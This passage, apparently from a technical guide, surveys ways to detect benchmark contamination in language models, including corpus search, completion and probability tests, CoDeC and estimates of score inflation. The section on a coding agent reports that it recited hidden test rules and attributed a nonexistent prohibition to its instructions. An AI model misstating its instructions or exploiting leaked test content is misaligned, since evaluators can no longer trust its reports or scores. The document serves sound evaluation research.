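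ConTAM has two limits that matter for generation benchmarks. It measures a correlation, and flagged items may be easier anyway, for example because they cover well-known facts that appear on more web pages. It also needs enough clean items for comparison. SummEval has only 100 articles, all from one dataset, so if the training corpus contains a copy of that dataset, there may be no clean items left.

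A gain of zero doesn't rule out a leak either. *Olmo 3* compares models put through the same late stage of training on cleaned and uncleaned data. A search had found all of GSM8K in the uncleaned data, yet the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on that benchmark. The paper attributes this to the leaked copies having a different format from the test.

### Reworded copies and search by meaning

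An n-gram search misses a reworded test question if the rewording breaks up every long run of matching words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword test questions and try again whenever the detector still flagged the result. They tested several detectors on sets of 200 question pairs, half rewordings and half random, from three subjects of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. A 10-gram search found none of the reworded questions, whether in English or translated into Chinese. Models trained on such copies still scored far higher on the original test.

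Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, with a maximum of 1. In the same test, an embedding model trained mainly on English did well on reworded English questions but failed almost completely on the Chinese ones.

It is also hard to choose one similarity threshold for a whole benchmark. A value of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra, where all the questions resemble one another, but missed reworded sociology questions. A value of 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

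Yang and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to find the closest training examples and have a language model decide whether each one is a copy. On the reworded and translated questions, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed copies and false alarms (1 is perfect). It found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of coding examples written by an OpenAI model. This can happen without deliberate copying, because a model asked to invent exercises can produce ones similar to those it has seen.

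Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same approach to Olmo 3's data, including a 1% sample of the pretraining corpus. They then ran published filters on the confirmed reworded copies. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, or more than 0.3% of the copies of MBPP tasks. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces copies and 0.6% of the MBPP copies.

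A search can also miss copies if it checks too few matches. Only 28% of CodeForces problems had a copy as their closest match, but 76% had one among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match in CodeAlpaca, so they may have missed some copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs, but when the test problem was only part of the training problem, it missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not copies. With 100 candidates per test item, a 5% error rate would produce at least one false match for almost every item, so they had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

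They define a copy broadly, counting a training example if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By this standard, every MBPP task had at least one copy. But one of those tasks is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have done without seeing MBPP. Keeping the benchmark private would not have kept such examples out of the training data, so by the test Angulo and colleagues propose, the item itself hasn't leaked. *IronLLM* (2026) uses a narrower rule that excludes related examples constructed independently.

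The distinction will matter especially for news summarisation, because a search by meaning for a CNN article should find other outlets' reports of the same event, which don't contain the CNN reference summary.

Current pipelines combine both kinds of search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* measures shared 8-grams and 13-grams as well as embedding similarity, and compares overlapping pieces of text to help detect short copies inside long examples. It keeps about 20 candidates for each benchmark question. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges only those with a similarity of at least 0.75 or a word overlap of at least 50%, so it does not check reworded copies that fall below both limits. The developers remove examples that it rates as sufficiently serious leaks.

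Allowing small changes within an ordinary text search takes less computation. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches for runs of ten tokens but accepts similar words, insertions and deletions. In a test of 2,564 items from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, exact search flagged 338 items. The new method flagged 36 more, and a manual check confirmed 29 of these as real leaks. Of the 29, 18 had minor changes such as an added comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

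Reworded copies may still be common despite the small increase. The method compares texts word by word and can't match "U.S." with "United States", so it would miss most real paraphrases.

### Matches that give no answer away

Overlap can also be harmless. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that a search matches because both end with the same four answer options. Singh and colleagues found that math word problems often match on fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of". In a generation benchmark, harmless matches probably come from datelines, job titles, quotations and standard legal or medical phrases. In the hieroglyphic translation set, the looser search that flagged half of the test items looked for runs of eight characters, with a 70% threshold. Some of the items it flagged beyond the exact matches may be near-copies, but ancient formulas could also produce such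 matches.

*K2-Horizon* and *IronLLM* reduce the effect of common phrases in their searches by giving rare n-grams more weight, so an unusual name counts for more than "according to a statement from the". *MixtureVitae* filters out exam instructions and other boilerplate, then removes every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split. After this last step, the search can no longer find whole sentences that a benchmark's training and test splits share, as they do in the hieroglyphic set.

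A match can also be long and exact without revealing an answer, because benchmark builders often start from public documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a 13-gram search for 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks in samples of four corpora. For nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any sample. For the other three, BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, the matches came from encyclopedic passages, not leaked answers. The equivalent for SummEval would be a newspaper's reprint of the article without CNN's bullet points.

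To tell whether a flagged item really appears in the training data, and whether its answer does too, one has to open the matching documents. *Infini-gram mini* used a language model to sort flagged items by what the surrounding text contained. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, 82.6% of them appeared with the question and answer just as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. In an unfiltered crawl from January 2025, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. No more than about 3% were false matches, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

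The same audit found that 40.1% of items from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, were in DCLM-baseline. The search looked for SQuAD's passages, which come from Wikipedia, so this figure alone doesn't show that the questions or answers leaked. The share found also varied between crawls, from 2.7% in the January crawl to 33% in the next, so an auditor can't assume that a model is clean because a neighbouring crawl was clean.

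### Reading a developer's own audit

Leaks are often concentrated in a few datasets. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) searched its fine-tuning data for test items and removed 17.41% of one multilingual dataset and less than 1.4% of every other. It removed only 16 of the 92,728 examples in a summarisation dataset. This suggests little leakage from the benchmarks the developers searched for, but the dataset could still contain test items from others.

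Test items can enter the data at more than one stage of training. *Olmo 3* concentrated its search on the later part of pretraining because models seem to memorise most near the end. It found whole validation and test splits there, often inserted into templates. Spiesberger and colleagues later found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the model's data for reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. The Olmo team has since corrected this, and outsiders could find the error only because the data were public.

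### What to search for in SummEval

For SummEval, the machine-written summaries are probably the most informative strings to search for. The articles and references have been on news sites for years, so finding them doesn't show that the benchmark itself leaked. A sentence that a 2018 model composed is unlikely to appear anywhere except in released model outputs or files built from them. The auditor should choose summary sentences that don't occur in the article, since these older systems often copied from it. The auditor should also keep the released file's spelling and capitalisation, because some indexes search for exact text.

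If the search finds such a sentence, the auditor should open the document and check whether the human ratings appear beside it. Searching for the ratings alone would be useless, because a row of numbers from 1 to 5 could come from many unrelated sources.

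## Testing a model whose training data are not disclosed

For most leading models, an auditor can't search the training data and has to test the model itself for signs that it was trained on the benchmark. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had a disclosed training corpus.

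The choice of test depends on how much access the tester has to the model. Some tests need only the text that the model writes. Others need the probability that it gives to each token of a text, and a few need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An open model provides all three, while a commercial service may return only text. A positive result can be close to conclusive, but a negative result never rules out contamination, because a model can learn from a text without leaving a trace that the test detects.

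### Completing a partly shown item

The simplest test, which works with any chat service, is to give the model the first part of a test item and compare what it writes next with the real continuation. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, prevents random sampling from affecting the result. A long exact match is good evidence of exposure to the item if the model could not have guessed the text.

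The test assumes that a model can reproduce text from its training data, which is often false. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models recalled text word for word only after repeated exposure to it during training. Such recall was more likely with larger models and longer prompts. The test may therefore miss a benchmark item that occurred once in a large web crawl.

As in a corpus search, SummEval's machine-written summaries are more useful for this test than its reference summaries, especially when they are garbled. A capable model with the article in its prompt can guess much of a reference summary. But if a model receives the opening words of a garbled sentence and produces the same garbled ending, it has almost certainly trained on the released outputs. Correctly completing the human ratings would be much weaker evidence, because the experts gave most summaries a 5 for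 consistency and a model that always answers 5 would often be right.

There are several variants:

- The auditor hides a name, date or number and asks the model to fill it in. In a news article, the surrounding text may give the answer away.
- The model chooses the original wording from a list that also contains paraphrases. It will sometimes choose correctly by luck, so the result only means something over a whole dataset.
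- The auditor names the dataset and split and asks for examples from it. Sainz and colleagues used this approach to show that OpenAI's systems had memorised items from well-known benchmarks. It fails if the items appeared in the training data without the dataset's name.
- The model answers the same prompt several times, and nearly identical answers count as a sign of memorisation. Tasks that leave little freedom, such as multiple-choice questions, produce false alarms. Short sentences to translate probably would too.

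### Few-shot continuation in base models

A completion test leaves some doubt because the prompt already contains part of the item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 study of four base models cited earlier for its HumanEval results, avoids this problem by looking for test items that are not in the prompt.

The prompt contains three to eight solved examples, depending on the benchmark, followed by one test question. Normally, generation stops after the answer. The researchers switched off every stopping rule, so each model kept generating text until it reached a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens. They compared the extra text with the rest of the same test set, excluding the question and examples already in the prompt.

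An item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, all its answer options or background text, and the reference answer together. Capitalization and spacing can differ, but paraphrases don't count. For a programming task, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program doesn't count.

In one run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order and with their solutions. It reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. This output is hard to explain unless the model was exposed to the test file.

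The researchers also calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score, the ordinary benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong. The table shows the share of items leaked on six of the 20 benchmarks and the average score over all 20.

| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
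| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 85.17 | 80.01 | 77.95 | 79.86 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 68.55 | 75.03 | 76.48 | 78.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66, its OpenBookQA score from 98.60 to 14.20 and its GSM8K score from 91.21 to 17.21. Most of MiMo's loss comes from HumanEval, where its score falls from 98.78 to 25.76.

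The adjusted score may be lower than what a model would have scored without the leak, because the model gets no credit for an easy problem it memorised but might also have been able to solve. The adjustment can also penalise a model for items that didn't leak. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. Between 12.6% and 14.4% of its items were counted as leaked for each of the four models. The researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of exposure, but they still mark the items wrong. This accounts for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3, but very little of ERNIE's.

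The strict rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and some of its reference solutions differ. ERNIE wrote out the problem statement for 98.8% of the problems, but wrote out both the statement and the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%. A model can therefore have a low figure under the strict rule even if it has seen nearly all the inputs.

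In 16 of the 20 benchmarks, the score depends on a chosen option, a short answer or a number rather than free text, and the other four are programming tasks. The same procedure could work for summarisation, with a prompt made of article-summary pairs. But a news article is much longer than a quiz question, and a model that gets one word wrong would fail the strict rule. An auditor would probably have to accept long partial matches and check by hand that they don't come from a quotation or a reprint.

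The procedure also requires a base model, because a chat model is trained to stop after answering. Companies that sell access to a chat model rarely offer its base model.

### Hidden test rules recalled by a coding agent

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looks for leaks in an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent written instructions and then checks its work with hidden tests. In an earlier report, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these tests as if they were in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

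The replication tested two settings, with one attempt per task. In the first, the models solved tasks normally, and Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a possible hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. Kimi K3.1 Pro then stated a possible hidden rule in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

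An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be guesses. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the agent listed all four vocal ranges the hidden test checked. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices, so this example is less striking than it looks. In a stronger example, from a measurement task, the agent considered an extra correction on physical grounds, then rejected it because of a prohibition it attributed to its instructions. The instructions contained no such prohibition, and the agent's answer fell within the range the hidden test accepted.

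Score differences are weaker evidence of a leak than recalled content. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks and 68.0% of modified versions, but the modified tasks may be harder. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well agents located the right files in benchmark tasks and in matched control tasks from outside the benchmark. Agents did better on the benchmark tasks in every estimate, but the main results were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even a clear gap would not have identified training contamination as the cause. Comparisons with changed or newly written items are more useful for estimating how much a leak raises a score than for showing that one occurred.

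### Min-K% and other probability scores

An auditor with access to token probabilities can test a model without asking it to recite anything. The auditor feeds in the test item and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. This requires probabilities for text the auditor supplies, not only for text the model generates.

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so a text it was trained on should get a higher probability than one it wasn't. The simplest score is the average log probability of all the text's tokens, but predictable prose scores high whether or not the model was trained on it.

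Min-K% tries to reduce this problem by looking only at the least probable tokens. For a text x, let E be the K% of its tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. The score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E

The assumption is that a text contains more low-probability tokens, such as an unusual name, if the model was not trained on it. For a ten-token sentence and K = 20, E contains two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the score is −5.8. If the model has seen the sentence and gives them 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −2.0. The auditor flags texts that score above a chosen threshold.

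No single threshold works for all texts, because the score also depends on a text's subject, style and date. One remedy is to compare the text's probability with that of a similar text, such as the same sentence with synonyms. But a synonym may be rarer than the original word, which makes the original look more probable even without a leak. Another remedy is to compare the model with a second model that hasn't seen the text. For an old news article, a second model of similar ability would be difficult to find.

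### The order test

Oren and colleagues developed a test that uses the order of the items in a dataset file. A model trained on the file may assign the items a higher probability in their published order than in a random one. If the model was not trained on the file and the published order is arbitrary, every order should be equally likely to have the highest probability.

The auditor puts the items together in their published order and computes the log probability of the whole text. The auditor then shuffles the items B times and repeats the calculation. If b of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

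p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If none of 99 shuffles scores higher, p is 1/100, or 0.01, the smallest value that 99 shuffles can give. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses the same formula with 199 rearrangements in a different permutation test.

A p-value of 0.01 means that an unexposed model would produce a p-value this low one time in 100, not that there is a 99% chance of a leak. Someone who tests 100 clean combinations of model and benchmark should expect about one such p-value.

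The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file lists its articles by date or puts easy problems first, even a model that has never seen it may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Fu and colleagues doubt that the order is arbitrary in coding and reasoning benchmarks. In SummEval, the auditor should shuffle whole articles and keep each article's 16 summaries together, because separating them would make the text less coherent and so less probable.

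The order test can also miss a leak, because it only detects training on the dataset file with the items in sequence. A model trained on the same CNN articles from the news site would have received them in a different order, and a developer may have shuffled the file before training. The test's narrow focus is useful for SummEval, whose articles are widely available on the web, because a positive result would suggest that the model had trained on a copy of the benchmark itself.

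### CoDeC: adding an example from the same dataset

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that examples usually help a model. After reading one item from an unfamiliar dataset, a model picks up the format and vocabulary and assigns the next item a higher probability. If it has already memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt its recall.

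Their test, called CoDeC, measures the average log probability of each item twice, first alone and then after another item x′ chosen at random from the same dataset:

Δ(x) = average log p(x | x′) − average log p(x)

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If the extra example makes 85 of 100 items less probable, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, particularly those so varied that one item does not help predict another. Comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers is therefore useful. About 100 items gave stable scores, so SummEval's articles would be just enough.

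Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models with known training data. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing would give 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for the plain average log probability.

A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test set leaked. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also got a high score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. Training on reworded questions had a similar effect, which is useful for finding altered copies. But CNN/DailyMail has a large training split that any developer may legitimately use, and a model trained on it could get a high score on the test split without having seen any test articles.

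### How often detectors are right

The detectors look much worse when the seen and unseen texts come from the same source. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions behind the tests, such as the assumption that seen texts are more probable. From their own experiments and earlier work, they found that six can fail. The other two have requirements that make them hard to evaluate.

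They tested 12 scores, including three versions of Min-K%, on up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each dataset. The AUC here measures how well a score separates individual seen texts from unseen ones. On pretraining data, the average AUC over the 12 scores ranged from 49.0% to 51.8% for Pythia 6.9B and from 49.0% to 53.3% for OLMo 2 7B, about as good as guessing. They suspect that models learn the general patterns of such large corpora rather than the individual texts.

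Results on fine-tuning data varied much more. A score based on the first 200 tokens reached 99.4% on one medical dataset and 58.9% on another, though both were used to train the same model. Leaks during fine-tuning are therefore sometimes easy to detect, but the auditor won't know in advance whether this is true of a particular dataset.

When Fu and colleagues took the seen and unseen texts from different fields, the AUC depended mainly on which field had the more predictable prose. Similarly, if researchers test an old news benchmark by comparing CNN articles from before 2019 with articles from last month, the scores may reflect only how news topics and writing have changed.

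Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference. LLM Dataset Inference combines several weak scores, such as Min-K%, over a whole set of texts and compares the result with that of a similar set the model is known not to have seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison set with a small language model. Across 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

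A controlled test with four Pythia models used 2,000 texts from each of several dataset splits, some seen in training and some not. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC flagged every split as seen, including the unseen ones. Zawalski and colleagues report 99.9% for CoDeC, but their unseen datasets were newer and came from other sources, so the two results don't conflict. CoDeC seems able to recognise the kind of text a model trained on, but not which split of a dataset it trained on.

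The next test used OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on the training split of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three training splits at each of three model sizes. It got 12 of 18 cases right, fewer than the 15 from always answering "not seen". Each comparison set was the benchmark's test split, and Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the splits differ in difficulty or style.

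Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because it had too little data. With 2,000 texts, its generator produced imitations so poor that a classifier could tell them from the real texts without using the model under test. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly the full datasets, correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but few generation benchmarks have that much text.

The researchers also applied two of the methods, CoDeC and LLM Dataset Inference, to Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose developers haven't fully disclosed the training data. Gemma 3 had the lowest CoDeC scores and was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag on GSM8K's training split. The researchers infer that Gemma 3 probably wasn't trained on that split. This inference is weak because the same methods often failed on models with known training data.

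Zarzecki and colleagues did not test free-form generation benchmarks, so the error rates for summarisation and translation are unknown. The rates may well be higher for SummEval, which has only 100 articles.

### How small a leak a test can detect

A negative result can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test is too weak. Shihab and colleagues show how to estimate which leaks a test could have found. Suppose a model has seen a fraction α of the benchmark's items. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of unseen items. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the leak, the smallest detectable fraction with m items is roughly

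α ≈ 2.486 / (e · √m)

The formula assumes that the auditor has many more unseen texts for comparison than test items. When e = 0.5, the smallest detectable fraction is about 50% with SummEval's 100 articles and would be about 5% with 10,000.

An e of 0.5 is optimistic for pretraining data. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, an e of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 64%. An AUC of 52%, more typical of Fu and colleagues' results, corresponds to an e of about 0.07. The formula then gives a fraction above 1, so a test on 100 articles would probably miss the leak even if the model had seen all of them.

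These figures are only rough guides. Shihab and colleagues found that this kind of formula gave the wrong sample size in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. They recommend simulating the actual test instead, and also checking whether a program can distinguish the seen comparison texts from the unseen ones by wording alone. If it can, a difference in the model's scores may have nothing to do with training.

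Their own experiment is relevant to leaked references. They continued training a small model, Pythia-160M, on question-and-answer items from SQuAD, with five repetitions and a clean run for each. Exact copies left the clearest signal, followed by paraphrases and then copies with scrambled word order. Exposure to the answers alone produced only an apparent signal, which came from drift unrelated to the leak. A leaked summary could be easier to detect, since SQuAD answers are only a few words long and the model is tiny. Still, the result suggests that these tests may not find target-only contamination.

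### Limiting false accusations

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether individual texts were in a model's training data by comparing each one with a set of texts known not to have been in it. Each suspect text gets a p-value, which is low if few of the comparison texts show equally strong signs of having been used in training. The method then chooses which texts to flag, with a guarantee that the error rate among them stays below a limit set in advance.

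This is more useful to an auditor than a score alone, especially if the auditor plans to accuse a developer in public. But the guarantee covers only false accusations, not missed leaks, and it requires unseen texts comparable to the suspect ones. The publisher of a new benchmark can hold back some items for this purpose. Nobody did so for SummEval, and recent news articles would be a poor substitute.

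Publishers can also place marks in a test set before its release, as *DyePack* does, which gives an exact false-positive rate without token probabilities.

### After reinforcement learning

Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the signs that a model was earlier trained on benchmark questions. The researchers fine-tuned models on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks and tested whether ten detectors could tell these questions from the other half.

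Reinforcement learning on clean questions made contamination harder to detect in a model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average AUC of the three detectors that use only token probabilities fell from 73% to 58%, and longer training brought their AUCs close to 50%, the level of chance. The AUC of the best detector, which also needs a reference model, fell from 89% to 80%.

Most of the inflation in benchmark scores remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same stages without the leak. In another experiment, the leak came at the end of training, and most detectors were near chance from the start. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not seen, so its confidence on leaked and unseen questions differed little. A clean result from a probability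 test is therefore poor evidence that a current reasoning model is uncontaminated.

Test items can also enter the reinforcement learning data. The model then learns from rewards for its own answers rather than by predicting the item's text, so tests like Min-K% have little to detect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this exposure made no significant difference to scores, although the training was short.

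Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, propose a test based on the tendency of a model trained by reinforcement learning to settle on one way of solving a problem. The auditor asks the model for a solution, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. At every token of both answers, the auditor measures the entropy, which is high when the model is undecided between several tokens. If the two sequences of entropies are very similar, the model has probably followed the same path twice, and the test flags the problem as possible contamination.

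On mathematics and logic problems, this method improved the AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods, which were close to guessing. It may not carry over to summarisation, because two good summaries of the same article are likely to resemble each other anyway.

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for traces of contamination inside the model. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's representations of a problem at each layer. One sign of contamination was that the representations were more sensitive to small changes in the input after reinforcement learning on contaminated data. The method detected contamination better than tests based on a model's output, but the experiments covered only reasoning models.

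### Matching the test to the available access

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that auditors record, along with the result, what may have leaked, what access to the model the test assumes, which texts they used to calibrate the test and how often it gives false alarms. It also recommends recording the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

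Only the first row of the table below applies to a commercial judge that returns only text. Someone testing an open model can use every row, and should start with the tests that can produce recognisable test content, because readers can check that evidence directly.

| Access needed | Test | Strength of a positive result | Strength of a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Completing a partly shown item | Strong if the match is long, exact and hard to guess | Very weak |
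| Text from a base model, with stopping rules off | Few-shot continuation | Very strong for the items reproduced, unless one item can be derived from another | Very weak |
| Probabilities for supplied text | Min-K% and similar scores | Weak, since style, topic or date may explain it | Very weak, especially after reinforcement learning |
| Probabilities for supplied text | Order test | Strong evidence of exposure to the dataset file, if its order is arbitrary | Weak, since the leak may have come from other pages or a shuffled file |
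| Probabilities for supplied text | CoDeC | Moderate evidence of exposure to the dataset or similar data, but not to a particular split | Weak |
| Probabilities for supplied text, plus comparable unseen texts | LLM Dataset Inference or the method with a limited error rate | Strong if the unseen texts are truly comparable | Depends on the number of items and the size of the leak |
| Probabilities for the model's own answers | Comparing two solutions, as Tao and colleagues do | Moderate for mathematics and logic, unknown for summaries and translations | Weak |
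| Weights | Comparing internal representations, as Gwak and colleagues do | Moderate for reasoning models, unknown for other uses | Weak |

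## Estimating how much a leak raises a score

Finding a leak doesn't tell an auditor how much it raised the score, which can depend on how many copies of the test were in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Even one copy made the reference solutions much more probable to the models, the kind of trace a probability test is designed to detect. But models trained on up to ten copies solved hardly any more problems than models trained on none. At about 100 copies, the score jumped close to the maximum.

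### Score inflation as a difference of differences

The obvious way to measure the effect is to compare the exposed model with an otherwise identical clean model on the leaked test. This comparison overstates the inflation because test items are also good training material. A model that trains on thousands of professional translations may become slightly better at translating anything. Score inflation is only the part of the gain that doesn't carry over to fresh material, so the gain on a fresh test has to come off:

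inflation = (L₁ − L₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

L is a score on the leaked test, and F is a score on the fresh test. The subscript 1 marks the exposed model and 0 the clean model.

Suppose a clean translation model scores 30 BLEU on the leaked test and 26 on the fresh one, while the exposed model scores 42 and 28. The exposed model beats the clean one by 12 points on the leaked test and 2 on the fresh test, so the inflation is 10 points. The two tests don't have to be equally hard, because the formula compares the two models on each test separately.

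The formula also works for an LLM judge if correlation with human ratings replaces BLEU. The auditor would need one judge trained on SummEval's ratings, a matching judge that wasn't, and a newly rated set of summaries. The controlled experiments on translation and summarisation leaked inputs and references, not human ratings, so they don't show how much leaked ratings would inflate a judge's correlation.

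### A controlled leak in machine translation

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, the 2025 translation study by Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on generated text. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters (1B and 8B) on the same 325 billion tokens. The leaked test was WMT 2023, in ten translation directions. They first removed 681 items that overlapped heavily with the training data, leaving 9,491. The fresh test was WMT 2024, which shares five of those directions.

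To create each exposed model, they went back to a saved copy of the clean model from partway through training. They then continued with the same data, except that test items replaced a few of the training examples. The exposed and clean models therefore had the same starting point and saw the rest of the data in the same order. There were 42 conditions for each model size, which differed in three ways:

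- the model saw the source sentences, the reference translations or both together;
- the leak came 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or was spread evenly between 30% and 90%;
- each item appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

Full contamination consistently raised scores on the leaked test. The largest gain was about 9 BLEU points for the 1B model and 30 for the 8B model, and the average gain was 2.5 times as large for the 8B model. These figures include any real improvement in translation. Subtracting the gains on WMT 2024 leaves a difference of up to 26 points.

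The published scores are enough for the full calculation in four translation directions. The table covers the 8B model with full contamination 90% of the way through training. Each cell shows the gain on WMT 2023 minus the gain on WMT 2024, and the resulting inflation in BLEU points.

| Direction | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 3.4 − 1.1 = 2.3 | 9.7 − 1.9 = 7.8 | 16.6 − 2.1 = 14.5 |
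| English to Russian | 1.6 − 2.2 = −0.6 | 7.1 − 3.4 = 3.7 | 12.2 − 3.7 = 8.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 2.4 − 1.9 = 0.5 | 9.6 − 3.0 = 6.6 | 18.3 − 2.9 = 15.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1 | 8.7 − 1.8 = 6.9 | 17.0 − 2.2 = 14.8 |

With a single copy, a large part of the gain was real improvement, and for Russian the model gained more on the fresh test than on the leaked one. Gains on the fresh test hardly grew after ten copies, so almost all of the gain from further repetition was inflation. For the 1B model, 100 copies inflated scores by 4.1 to 5.2 points in the same four directions.

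Leaking only the sources or only the references had small, inconsistent effects, and repetition didn't increase them much. For English to German with 100 late copies, the 8B model gained 0.1 points on the leaked test from the sources alone, 2.2 from the references alone, and 16.6 from the pairs.

The pairs in the main experiment had exactly the format of the test prompt. In a variation, the model saw each source and its reference as two separate texts. The separate texts raised scores more than the references alone but less than the formatted pairs. The effect was stronger when both texts fell in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes in one training step. Leaked sources and references can therefore inflate scores somewhat even if a benchmark keeps them in separate files.

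The timing of the leak also mattered. In one case, where 100 copies of the German-to-English test data were added early in training, the 8B model's score peaked at about 70 BLEU and then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. The clean model finished at 33.6. Late leaks produced smaller peaks but inflated the final score more. Spreading test items evenly through training inflated it the most, which is worrying because developers usually shuffle their data.

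A leak also helps only if the model has had some other training in the language. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked test sets for Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, which were otherwise absent from the training data. Even with 100 copies, the 8B model scored below 2 BLEU in all three. Among the languages that were in the training data, the leak raised scores more for translation out of English, where the clean model was weaker, than for translation into English.

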